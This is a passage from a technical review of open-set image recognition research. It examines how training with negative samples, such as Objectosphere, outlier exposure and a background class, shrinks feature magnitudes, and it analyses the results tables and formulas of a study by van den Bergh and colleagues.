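On P2, PROSER trained without real negatives did as well as EOS trained with almost 32,000 of them, and its closed-set accuracy was higher (0.698 against 0.664). This reflects the weakness of P2's real negatives as much as the strength of the artificial ones. On P1, where the real negatives were useful, PROSER achieved less than a third of EOS's gain, and on P3 it did worse than ordinary training. Using both real and artificial negatives gave the best result on P1 and P2. Bisgin and colleagues also used real negatives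 to choose the number of background outputs, so PROSER was not entirely independent of them.

Mixtures of known classes are limited because they contain only what the known classes contain. A blend of two dog breeds may help mark the boundary between them, but it teaches the network nothing about wheels or leaves.

These results do not show how Objectosphere would perform with selected or generated negatives. Van den Bergh and colleagues trained it on the large protocols with real negatives only and deliberately left out generative methods. Bisgin and colleagues suggest that generated negatives might improve EOS, but they did not train EOS with them. Moving the negatives closer to the known classes could also cause magnitude collapse.

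## When the negative examples resemble the known classes

Negatives close to the known classes are usually more useful for training than distant ones, but they can be too close. A digit network trained with the letter l as a negative receives nearly identical images with contradictory targets, since the 1 should have a long feature vector and the l should have one of zero length. Van den Bergh and colleagues argue that this harms the known class, because its feature vectors shrink towards the origin along with those of the negatives. They call this magnitude collapse and use it to explain why the uniform target and the norm penalty work well on small benchmarks and poorly on large ones.

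### Five training methods and five scores

Their study treats an open-set classifier as two separate parts, a training method and an acceptance score. They combined five training methods (ordinary cross-entropy, ARPL, a background class, OE and Objectosphere) with five scores (softmax, largest logit, OpenMax, PostMax and GHOST), giving 25 combinations on each benchmark. They label OE and Objectosphere "magnitude-manipulating" because both shorten the features of negatives, Objectosphere by design and OE as a side effect.

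They trained every network from scratch, since a pre-trained network might already have learned from images of the unknown classes. They trained a ResNet-50 for 120 epochs on the ImageNet protocols and a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR+N. On P2 they repeated the experiment with Swin-B, a transformer.

A training method's contribution is its result minus that of cross-entropy with the same score. On P3, Objectosphere and cross-entropy both have an AUOSCR of 78.1 with the softmax score, so Objectosphere contributes nothing there. With PostMax, Objectosphere has 76.9 and cross-entropy has 78.9, a contribution of −2.0 points. If training and scoring worked independently, the contribution would be the same with every score. It was roughly the same for networks trained without negatives, but on the ImageNet protocols it varied with the score for networks trained with them.

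### Shorter features for the known classes

Van den Bergh and colleagues compared the feature norms of known, negative and unknown samples. On P3, OE and Objectosphere pulled the norms of known samples towards zero, where they overlapped with those of the other two groups. Cross-entropy, ARPL and the background class kept the known samples' norms larger. OE has no term for the norm, so Objectosphere's norm penalty cannot be the only cause of the small norms.

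For each known class, the researchers then calculated the average feature norm and the CCR at the threshold chosen on validation data, and fitted a straight line relating the two. On P1 the norm explained less than 10% of the variation in CCR for most networks. On P3 it explained up to 38% for the magnitude-manipulating methods, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. The system most often rejected or mislabelled inputs from classes with short features.

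This supports the account, with some reservations. The fit pools all five scores, so the 151 known classes of P3 supply 755 points, and each group of five shares one average norm. The points are therefore not independent, and a test that assumes they are will overstate the significance of the fit. The direction of cause is also unclear, because a class that is hard to recognise for other reasons would probably have short features too.

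On CIFAR+N the norm explained even more, up to 80%, and only OE and Objectosphere showed a significant positive link. But this figure depends on four average norms, because CIFAR+N has four known classes and the published fits use one trial. OE and Objectosphere also did very well on CIFAR+N, so a close link between norm and CCR does not prove damage.

### Letters that look like digits

To study the effect where the resemblance is easy to see, van den Bergh and colleagues built a test from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters. The digits were the known classes, the letters a to m the negatives and the letters n to z the unknowns. The negatives include i and l, which can look like a 1, and g, which can look like a 9. (The paper also lists q as a negative that resembles the 9, but q belongs to the second half of the alphabet and hence to the unknowns.)

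OE and Objectosphere pulled the features of both the 1 and the 9 towards the origin. The table gives the CCR, in per cent, for these digits at the threshold chosen on validation data. Each range runs from the worst of the five scores to the best.

| Known class | Cross-entropy | ARPL | Background class | OE | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 94.1–97.6 | 86.7–96.9 | 67.0–94.8 | 65.7–86.6 | 58.1–88.7 |
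| Digit 9 | 89.5–91.9 | 89.5–92.2 | 92.4–95.6 | 94.2–97.2 | 93.6–95.3 |
| Other digits | 86.7–97.9 | 83.8–98.0 | 95.2–99.5 | 96.7–99.8 | 97.7–99.6 |

Objectosphere's CCR on the digit 1 fell as low as 58.1%, and even with the best score it stayed below cross-entropy's worst result. The features of the digit 9 shrank too, but its CCR was higher with OE and Objectosphere than with cross-entropy. Short features evidently do harm only when the score no longer separates them from those of the negatives.

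The average over all digits may not have fallen either. Even if Objectosphere had its worst score on every digit, its average would be 93.3%, assuming the ten digits are equally common. The corresponding figure for cross-entropy is between 87.7% and 97.3%. The damage is an imbalance between classes, which an average can hide. In the 2018 digit test by Dhamija and colleagues, Objectosphere had a CCR of 0.979 at an FPR of 0.1 on Devanagari. If all the errors fell on a single digit, that digit would have a CCR of about 0.79, so the test could have had a milder version of the same problem.

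The background class also did poorly on the digit 1 with some scores. Van den Bergh and colleagues write that the methods outside the magnitude-manipulating group had class-wise CCRs between 83.8% and 98%. That is true of cross-entropy and ARPL, but the background class ranged from 67.0% to 99.5%. Its worst result on the digit 1 was about as low as that of OE, and its best was 94.8%, close to cross-entropy. Training with a background class thus kept the information needed to recognise a 1, but some scores did not use it.

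Whether rejecting a 1 is a mistake also depends on which inputs the system will encounter. The test images contain the letters n to z, so they include no i or l. A network that has learned to assign low confidence to vertical strokes therefore rejects some 1s without any benefit on this test. In an application where the letter l appears, a network that accepts 97% of the 1s and cannot distinguish them from l would also accept nearly every l.

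### Where ambiguous inputs end up

The formulas show why an input that could be either known or negative gets a short feature vector, even without a norm penalty. Let π again be the probability that such an input is known, weighted by how often it occurs in training, and suppose that it must belong to class 1 if it is known. The ideal output under EOS gives class 1 a probability of π + (1 − π)/C and every other class (1 − π)/C. The difference between the logit of class 1 and any other logit is the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities:

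z_1 − z_c = log(1 + C · π/(1 − π))

With ten classes, this lead is 6.9 for an input that is 99% certain to be known and 2.4 for one equally likely to be the digit 1 or the letter l. Without bias terms, the lead is proportional to the feature norm for a fixed feature direction. The ambiguous input can therefore have a feature vector about a third as long as that of a clear digit. EOS allows extra length in directions that leave the logits equal, but weight decay discourages it. The same calculation applies to OE.

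The norm penalty adds a preference of its own, which depends on its exact form. Under the 2018 version, the expected penalty for an ambiguous input with norm r, divided by λ, is

π · (ξ − r)² + (1 − π) · r²

for r up to ξ. Its derivative is 2(r − πξ), which is zero at r = πξ. An input with an even chance of being known belongs halfway to the margin.

With the term for known samples as van den Bergh and colleagues print it, max(0, ξ − r²), the expected penalty becomes

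π · (ξ − r²) + (1 − π) · r² = πξ + (1 − 2π) · r²

for r up to √ξ. If π is below 0.5, this grows with r and is lowest at the origin. If π is above 0.5, it falls with r and is lowest at √ξ. At exactly 0.5 every norm between the two is equally good. The table compares the two penalties for ξ = 10, the value chosen on P3, and adds the lead under EOS with ten classes.

| Probability of being known | Lead of class 1 under EOS | Best norm, 2018 penalty | Best norm, 2026 formula |
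|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 5 | anything from 0 to 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 3.2 |

Under the 2018 penalty, the feature norm rises gradually with π, the probability that an input is known. The 2026 formula makes the norm act as an on/off switch, and even a perfectly clear known sample needs a norm of only 3.2. If a known class resembles two equally common negative classes, its π would be about a third. The 2026 formula then favours a norm of zero, while the 2018 penalty favours a third of the margin.

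The formula may be a misprint. The paper describes ξ as the lower bound for the norm itself, which fits the 2018 version. Vareto and colleagues, who share a last author with the 2026 paper, print the 2018 version, and the pytorch-ood library implements it. Only the code behind the experiments can show which version they used. If they used the printed formula, the Objectosphere results do not test the original loss, and the low margin may partly explain the short norms of its known classes.

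Even so, the choice of penalty formula probably matters little for collapse. For an input on P3 with an even chance of being known, moving from equal logits to the ideal output lowers the expected EOS loss by 1.84. With the chosen λ of 0.001, moving from the origin to the best norm lowers the 2018 penalty by only 0.025 and does not lower the printed one. So near the origin, the uniform target almost entirely determines where an ambiguous input goes. This is inferred from the formulas, and no published experiment compares the two penalties, but it agrees with the finding that OE also collapses.

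### Why a background class keeps features long

To remedy this, Van den Bergh and colleagues recommend combining a background class with a magnitude-aware score. They argue that ordinary cross-entropy encourages features with large magnitudes, and that with a background class it does so for negatives as well as known samples.

An output has a probability above 1 − ε if its logit exceeds the sum of the exponentials of all the others, on a logarithmic scale, by more than log((1 − ε)/ε). In a network with C known classes and a background class, there are C other outputs, and the logarithm of their sum is at most log C plus the largest of their logits. It is therefore enough for the top logit to lead the next one by

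l = log((1 − ε)/ε) + log C

The lead equals the feature norm times a factor δ, where

δ = ||w_c|| · cos α_c − (largest value of ||w_k|| · cos α_k among the other outputs)

A norm above l/δ thus guarantees the required confidence. Weight decay keeps the weight vectors short and a cosine is at most 1, so δ is usually small and the norm has to be large.

This shows only that a long feature vector is sufficient, but the argument depends on its being necessary. It is also necessary. The sum of the other exponentials is at least as large as its largest term, so the lead must be more than log((1 − ε)/ε). For a probability of 0.99 on P3, a lead of 4.6 is necessary and 9.6 is sufficient. If δ is 1, the corresponding feature norms are also 4.6 and 9.6.

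OE and Objectosphere also train clear known samples with cross-entropy, which rewards long features for them, so the argument so far doesn't explain why these methods behave differently. The difference comes from the ambiguous inputs. With a background class, the ideal output for a stroke that is equally likely to be a 1 or an l is 0.5 for the 1, 0.5 for the background and 0 for the other nine digits. If the network gives those nine a total probability of 0.01, the logit of the 1 must exceed theirs by 6.1, compared with 2.4 under EOS. The feature vector stays long and points between the 1 and the background.

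By this argument, negatives should also have long features, but van den Bergh and colleagues found that negatives and unknowns had smaller norms than known samples in their background-class networks, much as after ordinary training. They call this surprising. It would be less surprising if they kept the class weights from the 2024 comparison by Bisgin and colleagues, which made each negative count for very little. Whatever the reason, the smaller norms suit scores such as PostMax and GHOST, which were designed with ordinary networks in mind.

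### Magnitude-aware scores on networks trained with negatives

The table shows how the remedy did on the ImageNet protocols, measured by AUOSCR in per cent.

| Protocol | Score | Cross-entropy | Background class | OE | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Softmax | 75.6 | 77.5 | 77.4 | 77.7 |
| P1 | PostMax | 76.7 | 77.7 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| P1 | GHOST | 77.1 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 78.0 |
| P2 | Softmax | 64.9 | 68.5 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
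| P2 | PostMax | 68.8 | 71.8 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| P2 | GHOST | 69.1 | 72.2 | 67.6 | 68.1 |
| P3 | Softmax | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
| P3 | PostMax | 78.9 | 79.7 | 77.0 | 76.9 |
| P3 | GHOST | 78.8 | 79.6 | 77.8 | 78.3 |

Training with a background class and scoring with GHOST or PostMax gave the best result on each protocol. With PostMax on P3, it reached 79.7, against 78.9 for cross-entropy and 76.9 for Objectosphere. Its lead over the best combination trained without negatives, ARPL with GHOST or PostMax, is 2.1 points on P2 but only 0.3 on P1 and 0.4 on P3. All five scores apparently use the same single training run for each method, so agreement between them does not make a small lead more certain.

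With the softmax score, Objectosphere shows no loss from collapse. It beats cross-entropy by 2 to 3 points on P1 and P2 and ties with it on P3, where its closed-set accuracy is lower (84.9% against 85.7%) but its AUROC is higher (87.8% against 86.4%).

The drawback appears only with better scores. On P2, changing from softmax to GHOST raised the AUROC of the cross-entropy network from 80.1% to 88.9%, but raised that of the Objectosphere network only from 85.1% to 86.0%. With GHOST, the Objectosphere network was therefore worse at rejecting unknowns than the cross-entropy network, even though only the Objectosphere network had trained on negatives. This is the best evidence in the study that the uniform target and the norm penalty remove information from the features. The network trained with a background class kept the full benefit of the better score and reached 90.3%.

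PostMax did the most harm, cutting Objectosphere's CCR at an FPR of 1% from 26.6% to 11.4% on P3. PostMax divides by the norm, which works against training that makes the norms of known samples larger. Van den Bergh and colleagues therefore also tried multiplying by the norm, which is closer to the scaled score of 2018. They report, without giving figures, that the harm on the large protocols remained.

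Their claim that magnitude manipulation can "irreversibly destroy discriminative information" is broader than the tables support. On P2, where the negatives and the known classes are all breeds of hunting dog, closed-set accuracy rose from 74.0% with cross-entropy to 74.9% with Objectosphere. (EOS lowered accuracy on P2 in experiments by Bisgin and colleagues, so the effect may depend on the training recipe.) Objectosphere was also often the best choice at strict thresholds. At an FPR of 1%, it had the highest CCR of all 25 combinations on P3 (26.6%, with the softmax score) and on P1 (75.9%, with GHOST). The background class led clearly only on P2, with 40.1% against Objectosphere's 32.3%, both with GHOST.

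The paper also says that magnitude-aware scores amplify both gains and losses, and contrasts a gain of 8.3 points for the background class on P3 with a loss of 1.2 points for Objectosphere. These figures seem to come from different measures. The loss matches Objectosphere's change in AUOSCR, but PostMax raised the background class's AUOSCR by only 1.9 points. A gain of about 8 points appears only in OOSA.

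### Thresholds for the background class

OOSA gives a less favourable picture of the background class. All figures are again percentages.

| Protocol | Score | Cross-entropy | Background class | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Softmax | 83.7 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| P1 | PostMax | 86.6 | 86.9 | 87.3 |
| P1 | GHOST | 87.5 | 89.0 | 83.9 |
| P2 | Softmax | 76.4 | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| P2 | PostMax | 79.4 | 79.2 | 73.9 |
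| P2 | GHOST | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| P3 | Softmax | 78.2 | 70.7 | 75.2 |
| P3 | PostMax | 79.1 | 79.4 | 71.4 |
| P3 | GHOST | 78.7 | 78.5 | 74.9 |

The background class with the softmax score had the lowest OOSA of all 25 combinations on every ImageNet protocol. Its OOSA on P2 was 65.2%, about half a point better than rejecting every image would achieve. As with Objectosphere, the likely reason is that van den Bergh and colleagues set the threshold on negative classes that the network had already learned to reject.

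Magnitude-aware scores fix most of this, which explains the large gains in OOSA. Even with these scores, the background class does not beat ordinary training on every protocol. On P2, it reached at most 79.7%, with the largest logit as the score, while cross-entropy with GHOST reached 80.0% and ARPL with GHOST reached 80.5%. On P3, its best result was 0.3 points above cross-entropy's. Anyone who uses a background class therefore has to choose the score carefully, and would benefit from setting the threshold on classes the network has not trained on.

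Magnitude-aware scores also don't always help a background class when the negatives are easy to tell from the known classes. On CIFAR+50, GHOST lowered the background class's OOSA from 93.6% to 92.8%, and PostMax lowered it to 93.1%.

### Results with a transformer

The Swin-B results on P2 agree with the main claim and in one respect strengthen it. OE and Objectosphere did worse than cross-entropy even with the softmax score, and magnitude-aware scores had mixed or harmful effects on their OOSA. The background class with a magnitude-aware score did better than all other combinations on every measure.

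The transformer scored lower overall than the ResNet-50. Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of training data for such a large model. P2 has only 30 known classes, and people normally use transformers pretrained on far larger datasets. In several pretrained transformers, unknowns had larger norms than known samples, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning these networks with similar negatives would cause the same collapse.

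### Giving the negatives less weight

A background class is not the only possible remedy. If the shared images of known and negative classes cause the collapse, giving each negative less weight should reduce it. With a weight of v instead of 1, an input that is known with probability π counts as known with probability

π / (π + v · (1 − π))

For a stroke that is equally likely to be a 1 or an l, giving negatives a weight of 0.1 raises the weighted probability of a 1 from 0.50 to 0.91. Under EOS, the ideal lead of the 1's logit over the other digits' logits then grows from 2.4 to 4.6, and the feature vector grows too. However, the network also accepts such letters more readily. Another option is to remove negatives that nobody could tell from a known class, such as a bare vertical stroke labelled l, from the training set. Van den Bergh and colleagues kept the weights fixed and used all the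 negatives, so the amount of collapse that either change would prevent has yet to be measured.
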